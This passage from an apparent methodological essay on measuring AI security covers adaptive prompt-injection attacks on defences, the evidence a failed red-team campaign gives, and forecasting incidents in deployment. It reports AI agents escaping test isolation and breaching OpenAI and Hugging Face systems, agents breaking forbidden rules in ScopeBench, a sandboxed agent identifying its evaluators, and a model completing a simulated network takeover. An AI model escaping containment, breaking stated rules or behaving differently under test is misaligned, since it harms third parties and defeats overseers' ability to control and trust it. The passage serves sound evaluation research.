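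Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted their methods to each one and had large computing resources. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attackers achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a standard fixed benchmark to 96% with adaptive attacks. The detector PIGuard did better than most, with an attack success rate of 71%.

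The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not measure the resources needed, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal would achieve. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the tests differed. Their attackers weren't the strongest possible either. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time.

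Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models against a more limited attacker. The attacker didn't know which defence it faced, learned only whether its attempts succeeded, and had six rounds to improve each attack. The table shows some of their results.

| Defence | Model protected | Success rate, fixed attack | Success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, which filters incoming text | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
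| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| DataFilter, which filters incoming text | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, which filters incoming text | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Adaptive attacks on PIGuard have now produced three success rates, 71%, 28.0% and 4.6%, and none of them is its true rate. They differ partly because the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' test could see the detector's confidence score, while the AutoDojo attacker could not. Nasr and colleagues also measured directly how much knowing about another defence, MELON, helped an attacker. The success rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it knew everything.

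In a few cases, mostly against weak defences, AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed attack, because the benchmark requires its attacks to differ from the ones it starts with. A real attacker can reuse an old attack that works, so an evaluator should run both adaptive and fixed attacks and report both success rates.

Some defences held up well. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent, which restricts what an agent may do, kept the adaptive attack's success rate close to the fixed attack's low rate. CaMeL, which tracks where information came from, was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL and a similar defence, ROPE, are immune by design to attacks that only change the wording, provided their policies are specified correctly. This is a deductive claim of the kind Herley and van Oorschot describe, and its weak point is the assumption about the policies.

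On four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds attack tests from existing agent benchmarks, likewise found no defence that was both secure and useful under adaptive testing.

### Naming the attacker and the effort

Recent models can resist old attacks very well. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1% of attacks reused from a public red-teaming competition. They then tested several models in 100 scenarios against an automated attacker, a group of cooperating AI agents. In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the model take a specific action unrelated to the user's request.

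The result depended heavily on which model powered the attacker. An attacker powered by any of three weaker Gemini models, with 150 queries per scenario, failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios. Another table in the report gives 99.1% resistance for one of these pairings, though, so the attacker may not have failed every time. An attacker powered by Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

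A team using only the weaker attackers could have reported no successes in 100 scenarios and an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate. That limit would have been correct for those attackers, but the stronger attacker's success rate was far higher. Even the 34% doesn't measure how often attacks cause damage in Google's products, because most of the requested actions were harmless in themselves and the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model.

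*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports 945 contests between attacking and defending models. The attackers' success rate was between 0% and 1% counting only the first round, and between 7.9% and 16.8% when 15 rounds were allowed. We can't tell from those two ranges alone how much the attackers learned, because an attacker who learned nothing but had an independent 1% chance in every round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time.

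Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. The three models had three times as many contests, so part of the gain may come from the extra tries. Still, the result suggests that one attacker's failure is a poor guide to what a different attacker would find.

### When a failed campaign is evidence

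Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do to support a defence is to try hard to break it and fail. How strongly a failed attack supports the defence depends on how likely the attackers were to succeed if the system was unsafe, and how likely they were to succeed even if it was safe.

Kaur gives these two chances symbols. A campaign is one complete attempt by an attacker or team, however many messages it takes. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. A single campaign then fails with probability $1-q_1$ against the unsafe system and $1-q_0$ against the acceptable one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

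$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

This is the earlier formula for a clean benchmark, with the campaign's chances of success in place of the two harm rates. Kaur measures the evidence in bits. One bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe, two bits quarter them, and so on. When $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$,

$$\text{evidence in bits} = n \log_2\!\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right).$$

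Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1. A campaign fails against an unsafe system 10% of the time and against an acceptable one 90% of the time, so failure is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable. One failed campaign therefore provides $\log_2 9$, or 3.17, bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. Someone who began with even odds should now think there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe. If the harm rate were 0.1% for an unsafe system and 0.05% for an acceptable one, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts, none of them producing harm, to provide as much evidence.

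Now suppose that $q_1$ is still 0.9 but $q_0$ is 0.85. A campaign is now only 1.5 times as likely to fail if the system is acceptable as if it is not (0.15 against 0.10), so each failed campaign provides 0.58 bits of evidence. Five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign in the other case. If both chances were 0.9, no number of failures would provide any evidence.

Kaur chose these values to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. They show why a high attack success rate isn't enough to make a good test. The attackers break unsafe systems 90% of the time in both cases, but we learn much from their failure only in the case with the low $q_0$.

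A $q_0$ of 0.85 means that attackers usually succeed against an acceptable system, which can happen when the definition of success is too loose. If the email team counted every reply that mentions a hidden instruction as a success, a skilled attacker would succeed against almost any assistant, including one that never acts on such instructions. A stricter definition would lower $q_0$ and make each failed campaign more informative.

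When a campaign succeeds, the likelihood ratio is $q_1/q_0$, which is 9 if $q_0$ is 0.1 but only 1.06 if $q_0$ is 0.85. In the second case, a success is weak evidence that the system is worse than an acceptable one.

### Testing the attackers on a system known to be vulnerable

An evaluator can't learn $q_1$ from a campaign that failed, because weak attackers fail against any system. The evaluator needs a positive control, a system known to have the weakness the campaign is meant to find. The attackers run the same campaign against the control, and the share of campaigns that succeed estimates $q_1$. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their attackers break them.

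*APEX* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents. Its developers tried an adaptive attack with one model and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. They left it out of their reported stress tests because it put little extra pressure on the defence, and they cautioned that this might not hold for other attacks or models. That was more careful than claiming the attack's weakness as a success for the defence. A control, in which the same attack was run against a system with a known weakness, could have shown whether the attack was any good.

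A control for the email assistant could be an older version with a known flaw or the current version without its filter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that red teams testing a model's safeguards should perhaps always attack an unguarded version too. If they break the unguarded version but not the guarded one, the safeguards probably made the difference. A dummy that obeys every instruction can expose a broken harness, but it can't be used to assess the attackers' skill because any attacker can defeat it.

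An easy control can also be misleading. The three weaker attackers that failed against Gemini 4 Argon had broken an earlier model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in more than 80% of scenarios. A team using Flash as its control would have had good reason to trust its clean result on Argon. That result showed that Argon was much harder to break than Flash, but not that Argon would withstand a better attacker. The control should be a system that only just counts as unsafe, because a weak campaign would miss such a system.

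A few control campaigns give only a rough estimate of $q_1$. If attackers break the control in 9 out of 10 campaigns, the exact 95% interval for $q_1$ runs from about 56% to 99.7%. At the lower end, with $q_0$ at 0.1, a failed campaign provides about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. It provides even less if the system under test can recognise an evaluation and behave better during it than the control did.

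Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable, which is hard to find for the reasons Herley gives. Kaur uses an upper bound instead, which gives a cautious answer because the evidence from a failed campaign shrinks as $q_0$ rises. If the team knows only that $q_0$ is at most 0.5, and $q_1$ is 0.9, a failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

### Why a hundred probes are one trial

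If a tester sends the assistant 100 messages and chooses each one after seeing the result of the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. The messages share the tester's skills, habits and blind spots, so if the tester has misunderstood how the assistant works, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Entering $n = 100$ in the formula would turn 3.17 bits into 317, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester, or a new random seed for an automated attacker, and pass nothing on from the first.

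The distinction matters when results seem overwhelming. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Only one defence, a check on the model's output, prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. If those were independent trials, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate.

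But the attacker developed its strategies over hundreds of rounds, learning from earlier replies, so there were far fewer than 15,000 independent trials. From one failed campaign, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a similar campaign would have at most a 95% chance of success. The defence's design may be a better reason to trust it than the number of failed attempts. Ordinary application code checks every response before the user receives it, so the defence doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

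Resetting the attacker after every scenario makes trials more independent, but it also weakens the attacker, which can't reuse what worked before. Kurakin and colleagues ran their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash with an initially empty database of attack strategies. When the attacker couldn't add to the database, the model resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, the model resisted in only 5%. If real attackers would remember what worked, the evaluator should let the test attacker keep its strategies too, and count the whole series of scenarios as one campaign.

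### Wording the result

After several campaigns against the email assistant, the company might write:

> In March 2027, three pairs of testers from an outside security firm tried to make version 4.2 of the assistant forward a private file. Each pair worked separately for 20 hours, could send up to 100 messages, and had read the filter's source code. None succeeded. Under the same limits, ten other pairs from the firm tried the same thing on version 3.9, which has a known weakness, and nine succeeded.

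These observations support the inference that version 4.2 is harder to break than version 3.9 for attackers with this skill, access and time. They are weaker evidence of how often such attackers would break version 4.2. After three failed campaigns, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a fourth pair would succeed is still 63%. Reporting that "Version 4.2 withstood expert attack" would omit that limit and imply that the result covers experts with more time or with attack tools that didn't exist in March 2027.

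## Predicting how a system will hold up in production

Before the company gives the assistant to all its staff, it wants to know how many successful attacks to expect each month. In the test, 1% of hostile messages succeeded. To predict the monthly number, the company also has to estimate how many hostile messages will arrive, which the evaluation team never had to do.

Suppose the assistant will read 2 million messages a month. Let $N$ be that number, $h$ the share of messages that carry a hostile instruction, and $p$ the chance that the assistant obeys one. Then

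$$\text{expected successes per month} = N \times h \times p.$$

If 1 message in 100,000 is hostile, the assistant will receive 20 hostile messages a month and obey one every five months on average. If 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it will receive 2,000 a month and, based on the same test result, obey about 20 of them.

The exact 95% interval for the success rate was 0.33% to 2.32%, which gives 0.07 to 0.46 successes a month under the first assumption about hostile mail and 7 to 46 under the second. A larger test would narrow each sevenfold range, but it would not help much because the two assumptions would still differ by a factor of 100.

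One prediction given earlier was that hidden instructions would cause fewer than ten mail leaks between January and March. Over those three months, the company should expect 0.6 successful attacks in the first case and 60 in the second. The prediction would almost certainly come true in the first case. In the second, it would almost certainly fail, even if only half of the successful attacks leaked any mail.

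### What else a forecast needs

The number of attacks is only one of the things that the company has to find out elsewhere.

| Input | What the email test left open | Where the company could look |
|---|---|---|
| How often attackers try | The team sent only hostile messages | A random sample of real mail |
| What they target | The team chose the demands itself | Past incidents, and which accounts hold valuable files |
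| Permissions and other controls | The harness had one set of tools and filters | Settings in production, and authorised attacks on the live system |
| How fast staff respond | Nobody was on duty | Unannounced exercises |
| How the system changes | The team tested one version | Records of updates, and a new test after important ones |

An average can also hide how successful attacks are spread over time. Suppose attackers write one new message each month and send it to 2,000 mailboxes. If 1 in 100 such messages always works and the others never do, the average is 20 successes a month, but all 2,000 copies succeed in one month out of 100 and none succeed in the rest. A company that had prepared for 20 small incidents every month would be badly unprepared for the month when all 2,000 succeed. Attackers who discover which message works will also keep sending it, so the 1% success rate would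 no longer apply.

Updates cause a similar problem. A new version of the assistant could again obey 5 of the 500 test messages, but a different 5. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers compared benchmark scores before and after adding irrelevant text to the questions. In the median comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while the scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. If the new version has become vulnerable to the kind of message that attackers send, incidents will rise even though the test result hasn't changed.

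### When two sound studies don't make a forecast

These inputs usually come from separate studies, so multiplying their results together may not give a well-supported prediction. Reynolds warns that two well-supported steps need not form a supported chain. To find the gaps, he describes the start and end of each step in five fields: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the end of the first step differs from the start of the second in any field, connecting them requires separate evidence.

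Reynolds distinguishes benchmark responses, the output of a product, the work that remains after people have reviewed it, and the consequences. For the email assistant, the four stages might look like this:

| | Benchmark | Product | Workflow | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The bare model | The assistant with its filter and tools | The assistant and the employees who approve its actions | The company and its clients |
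| Population | Hostile instructions from a public test set | The team's 500 messages | Hostile messages that reach real mailboxes | Hostile actions that employees failed to stop |
| Conditions | No tools or filter | The test harness | Real permissions and busy employees | The company's procedures for limiting damage |
| Outcome | A reply that follows the instruction | A success counted by the judge | A hostile action that goes through | A client loses money or privacy |
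| Period | The date of the benchmark run | The date of the email test | A trial month | January to March |

The columns differ in every field. A good benchmark score for the model inside the assistant therefore doesn't support a claim about clients' losses, even if people call both "security."

Reynolds describes two ways a chain can fail. In the first, the steps don't connect, as with the two studies of legal work described earlier. In his example, a model correctly answers 90% of questions about texts it has been given, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Neither study measured how often the tool missed cases, so both results can be correct even if it overlooks an important case in 20% of requests and 20% of the final memos are defective.

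The second failure is harder to spot because the steps do meet. Let $B$ be an assistant's test result, $D$ whether it attempts a hostile action, and $Z$ whether the action goes through after an employee has had a chance to stop it. Reynolds's formula for combining the steps is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

One study may estimate how often assistants with a given test result attempt hostile actions, and another may estimate how often employees let such actions through. The formula requires the employees' rate for assistants with that test result, but the second study may give only an average over all assistants. The average is a safe substitute if employees are equally good at stopping hostile actions from any assistant.

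A hypothetical comparison shows how this can go wrong. Two assistants each receive the same 1,000 hostile messages. Employees stop every crude attack but only 6 of every 10 convincing ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks obeyed | 30 | 0 |
| Convincing attacks obeyed | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks that employees stop | 36 | 6 |
| Attacks that go through | 4 | 4 |
| Forecast from the employees' average | 6.4 | 1.6 |

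Four attacks succeed with each assistant. Employees stop 42 of the 50 attempted actions overall, or 84%, but applying that average to both assistants would wrongly predict four times as many incidents with A as with B. B is better at resisting the crude attacks, which employees would have stopped anyway.

Finding this error requires some knowledge of the attacks. Comparing the five fields would not have revealed it, since both studies covered the same assistants, messages and employees. Reynolds also concedes that Kane's approach to validity can already include all these assumptions, so the audit mainly makes people write them down.

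The company can often avoid the chain by measuring the outcome it cares about. If it runs a trial with its own employees and counts the hostile actions that go through, it doesn't need to predict that number from the benchmark. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local result replaces the longer argument without confirming it. The trial still wouldn't show what happens after an update or in another office.

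### Test prompts, ordinary prompts and real attacks

Kaur measured how closely two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people type into chatbots. She compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. She compared the wording of the prompts and, separately, used a neural network to compare their meaning.

The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

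Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so a good set of attacks should look different from ordinary use, and the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are unrealistic. Testing that would require comparing them with real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Her figures don't show whether the benchmarks are close to real attack traffic or far from it. She thinks building a collection of real attacks is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

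She also gives a mathematical reason why even a perfect test score can't, on its own, put an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks in production. Suppose the assistant always obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations and resists all other attacks. These invitations make up 1 in 1,000 of the messages the team samples for its test, but half of real attacks. A test of 500 messages would include none of them about 61% of the time. The team would then report no successful attacks and an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate. That limit would be correct for the messages the team samples from, where attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, but real attacks would succeed half the time.

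Some tests are deliberately unlike normal use. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 security tasks in which they could reach the goal only by breaking a stated rule. In one task, an agent had to find out whether an ordinary help-desk account could read a restricted ticket, but it could do so only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which the instructions forbade.

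Across eight models, the estimated share of runs in which the agent broke the rules ranged from 13% to 66%. None of the tasks had a permitted way to reach the goal, so Caldwell and colleagues advise reading these rates as an upper bound on how often an agent would break the rules if it had one. This is reasonable, but it is an inference from the benchmark's design. A company that multiplied 13% by its monthly number of tasks would probably forecast far too many violations.

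### Grading the test claim and the deployment claim separately

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for limiting what people infer from a test environment. They list fifteen kinds of evidence, such as whether the test recorded what happened, whether someone can repeat it, and whether its results carry over to the real world. An evaluator decides which kinds a claim needs and grades each as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. The claim can't get a higher grade than its weakest necessary support. If $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of necessary kinds for claim $D$ and $e(d)$ is the grade of each, the limit is

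$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d).$$

They apply the rule to four examples:

| Test | Claim about deployment | Limit | Claim about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in a simulator | It will drive safely in a city | Weak | It handled the simulated situations |
| An attack detector on an experimental water plant | It will protect another water plant | Weak | It behaved as recorded on this plant, with these attacks |
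| AI agents using tools in a sandbox | They are safe with real accounts | Absent | They completed the tasks with the sandbox's permissions |
| A robot-arm controller in simulation | It is safe to work beside people | Weak | It performed as measured on ordinary tasks under matched conditions |

The email assistant is closest to the third example. Singh and colleagues grade the agents' limit as Absent because nobody tested whether the permission checks would contain an agent with access to a real account. They also give such a test a lower grade if it contains no hidden instructions. The email team's 500 messages would supply those instructions, but the limit would remain at Absent until somebody tested the permission checks.

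Claims about the tests can be graded higher than predictions about production because they require less evidence. "The agents completed these tasks with these permissions" is not a claim about real accounts, so the missing evidence about those accounts does not affect its grade. It can still be graded Strong only if everything else it depends on is Strong.

The paper's four grades are its own judgements about test setups it describes, not new experimental results. Much also depends on which kinds of evidence the evaluator considers necessary. Under the paper's rules, nobody may drop one just because its grade is inconvenient, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about which are necessary. A claim whose supports are all Strong may also fail if they don't work together, as the two invented assistants showed.

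Adding a control outside the model can change what evidence is needed to support a claim. If the company's mail server blocks all attachments to outside addresses, the claim that the assistant won't email files to outsiders depends mainly on the server's rule. The team should then test whether the rule works and whether the assistant has some other way to send a file.

### An attack range without defenders

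AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test of the Anthropic model in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The steps run from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

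These runs show that the model can carry out a long attack without human help in at least one environment. AISI infers that it can attack at least small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could break into well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

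Defenders could make an attack with so many steps much less likely to succeed. If each of the 32 steps independently had a 2% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack, the model would get through all of them undetected 52% of the time. With a 10% chance per step, that would fall to 3%. The 2% and 10% figures are invented, and AISI's test provides no way to choose between them. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, had automated protection but still had nobody responding to alarms.

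Forecasting how many companies will suffer such attacks would also require knowing how many attackers can use the model, how many of them already have access to a network, and how many networks are this weakly defended.

AISI is equally careful about the model's failures. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulated an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The model was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expects it would do better with more tokens.

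The result was soon out of date. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and that the model has now completed both ranges. The rise from 3 to 6 isn't strong evidence of improvement on its own, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But a forecast based on the model's failure in Cooling Tower would have been wrong as soon as the newer version was in use.

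### A test network that was not isolated

In July 2026, an evaluation caused the kind of harm that evaluations are supposed to predict. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models, mainly an internal research model, were undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

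The assumption that the controls would keep the models off the internet was wrong. The test environment shared infrastructure with other systems, and the models found flaws in that infrastructure and used them to get out. The statement "The agents have no internet access" was therefore only a prediction about how the controls would perform against the models inside. It needed its own evidence, such as a test in which skilled attackers started inside the environment and tried to get out.

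Such an escape can also spoil the test result. An agent that reaches outside systems is no longer taking the test its designers described, and it may find the answers there. Singh and colleagues treat harm outside the sandbox and corrupted evidence as separate failures, because a team could prevent only one of them.

The breach is a limited guide to what OpenAI's products will do because it happened under different conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the breach is weaker evidence about ordinary customers' use than it first appears. But the claim is about detection, and an attack can continue after a system detects it.

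A forecast of how quickly OpenAI would contain the next escape should consider how the company has responded to past warning signs as well as its written procedures. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, and failed to act on them.

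Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people interpret the breach. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the models did, and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, so even a realistic test may not predict their behaviour in production. Recognising a test may not be very hard. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) reports that an agent in one of the institute's sandboxes identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research activity, despite measures AISI had taken to prevent this. The experiment doesn't show whether an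 agent would act on what it finds out.

### Collecting evidence from real use

The company is most uncertain about how much of its mail is hostile, but this may be the easiest uncertainty to reduce. The company could have someone check a random sample of 10,000 messages for hidden instructions. If 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, the sample should contain about ten, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 20,000. If 1 in 100,000 is hostile, the sample will contain none about 90% of the time. The company could therefore tell the two forecasts apart with a few weeks of reading, provided that the readers can spot hidden instructions.

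The company could then run the assistant on real mail without letting it act, which Reynolds calls a shadow phase. The company would record the actions the assistant proposed while employees handled the mail as before. This would show how the assistant responds to attackers' current messages and how often it mishandles harmless ones. It wouldn't show how attackers will respond once they know the assistant can forward files.

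In a staged release, the company would first let the assistant act for a small group. This limits any damage, but a trial without a successful attack is weak evidence about the full release. Suppose the assistant handles 1% of the mail for a month and no attack succeeds. The 95% upper limit is then about 3 successful attacks a month in the trial, or 300 a month across the whole company. Even if 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, the trial should produce only 0.2 successful attacks, so there would probably be none in either case.

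The company could learn about permissions and defences by hiring testers to attack the live system, as EU financial regulation requires some firms to do. These tests use the real settings and the real staff, including any forgotten account that still has access to everything. But the testers choose how many attacks to make, so the results don't help estimate how often criminals will attack.

A recovery exercise measures what happens after an attack has succeeded. The company could simulate a hijacked assistant and time how long employees take to notice, shut off its access and find out what it sent. An assistant that forwards 60 files an hour would send 10 if employees stopped it after ten minutes and 480 if they stopped it after eight hours. Employees who know the date of the exercise will probably react faster than they would on an ordinary night, so an unannounced exercise gives a better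 estimate.

After release, monitoring can show whether the forecast still holds, but rare attacks are hard to pick out. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 hostile messages in a month and wrongly flags 0.1% of two million harmless ones would produce about 2,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alerts would be wrong. Employees could easily start to ignore the alerts. A low number of known incidents may then mean either that the assistant is secure or that nobody is looking carefully.

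Reynolds warns against relying on monitoring instead of testing before release, because a dangerous system would then harm users before anyone found out it was unsafe. He also recommends deciding in advance which changes will require new evidence. For the assistant, these might include a new model, a new tool, a different approval step or an unexpected incident. After each change, the company would need to repeat only the tests whose results that change could affect.

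He illustrates how to keep such claims narrow with an invented law firm that wants to use an AI research tool. The firm develops its procedure on old cases and tests it on later ones, with 200 requests of each type. Before looking at the results, it decides that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos may contain a serious defect, and that no untraceable citation may survive review. The invented results lead to different conclusions for different uses:

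| Use of the tool | Defective memos after review | One-sided 95% limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about termination clauses | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| The same questions, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Questions about notice periods | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Any use after a change of model or database | None tested | None | Unresolved |

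The second result fails even though only 1% of the memos were defective, because the firm had decided to rely on the upper limit, and 3.11% is above 3%. The fourth row is the easiest to forget. Testing on later cases supports a forecast for the tool as it was tested, and a new model under the same product name would need another test.

### Checking the forecast afterwards

A forecast is more useful if someone records it and compares it with what happens. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, publishes estimates of the probability that someone will exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. Anyone with records of exploitation can check these estimates. The system doesn't cover hostile emails, but the company could use the same format, with a defined event, a probability and a deadline.

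Suppose two employees forecast whether at least one attack will succeed next month. The first expects 0.2 successes on average. If attacks succeed independently, the probability of at least one success is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%. The second expects 20, which makes the probability almost 100%.

One common way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no attack succeeds, the first employee scores $0.18^2$, or about 0.03, and the second scores about 1. If an attack does succeed, the first scores about 0.67 and the second scores 0. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is a useful baseline to beat.

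A month without a successful attack can discredit a forecast of almost 100%, but one month is too short to confirm a forecast of 18%. If the 18% forecast is correct, the first employee should expect about two months with a successful attack over a year. Six or more would cast doubt on the forecast, because a correct forecast of 18% would produce that many only about 1% of the time.

Checking the parts of the forecast separately is even more informative. Suppose the company forecast 20 hostile messages and 0.2 successes, and later counted 400 hostile messages and 9 successes. The share of hostile messages was 1 in 5,000 rather than the forecast 1 in 100,000. The assistant obeyed 2.25% of the hostile messages, and a result at least that high would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were the 1% found in the test. Most of the error came from underestimating the number of attacks,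 but the test's success rate was probably also too low. If the company had recorded only the total number of successes, it might have blamed the evaluation team for the whole error.

These checks depend on finding the successful attacks and counting them by the forecaster's definition. The forecast can also change the outcome. If the company expects 20 successes a month and responds by removing the assistant's permission to forward mail, a low count in January doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The forecaster should therefore state which version of the assistant and which permissions the forecast assumes, and make a new forecast when either changes.

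## Deciding whether the security is good enough

Suppose the company trusts a forecast that about two attacks a month will succeed and that one in ten of those will expose a client's private file. That comes to 2.4 exposed files a year. The assistant is secure enough to release if the company tolerates five a year, but not if it tolerates one. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the company has to base its limit on something else.

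Setting a limit means comparing harms with benefits. The company needs to know how much time the assistant saves, how badly an exposed file hurts a client, and how many files employees already send to the wrong people. If employees expose six files a year and the assistant would take over that work, 2.4 might be an improvement. But the company also has to decide whether saving its staff time can make up for the harm that leaks do to its clients.

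Some industries have agreed on limits in advance. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point to functional safety, a branch of engineering that expresses acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. AI has little of this kind to borrow from. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed, only 79 tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. (A statute can also set the limit, which raises questions of its own.)

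### Value choices inside the rate

By the time anyone compares a rate with a limit, the people who designed the test have already made several value judgements.

The email team chose which harms to test. If it never tried to make the assistant recommend paying a false invoice, the 1.0% does not reflect that harm, however much it would cost a client. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, and that only 72 documented their blind spots.

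They also chose what counts as a success, and different groups of people can disagree systematically about that. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same AI responses as less toxic than women did. If a benchmark settles such cases by majority vote, the final label doesn't show whose view it reflects. The email company would face the same problem if its staff thought a leaked meeting time was trivial and its clients didn't.

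The least visible choice is how to combine mild failures with severe ones. A plain success rate weights them equally, and 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on such rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels.

The weights can reverse a comparison. For a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues used a four-level severity scale and asked experts to convert it into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose the company applied these weights to two assistants, one with ten failures at the mildest harmful level and the other with two at the worst. The first assistant has more failures, but its weighted total is 1, while the second's is 2.

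| Method of combining failures | Ten mild failures | Two severe failures | Which assistant looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them equally | 10 | 2 | The one with mild failures |
| Evenly spaced weights (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 3.3 | 2 | The one with mild failures |
| The experts' weights (0, 0.1, 0.4, 1) | 1 | 2 | The one with severe failures |

A team that doesn't assign weights to failures is in effect weighting them equally, which makes sense only if they are about equally bad.

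### How much evidence a release requires

Even with an agreed limit, the company won't know for certain whether the assistant meets it. It may release an unsafe system or needlessly delay an acceptable one. Let $C_u$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe system, $C_d$ the cost of a needless delay, and $L = C_u/C_d$. If $P$ is the probability that the system is unsafe, given the test result, the expected cost of releasing it is $P\,C_u$ and the expected cost of delaying it is $(1-P)\,C_d$. Releasing is at least as good as delaying when

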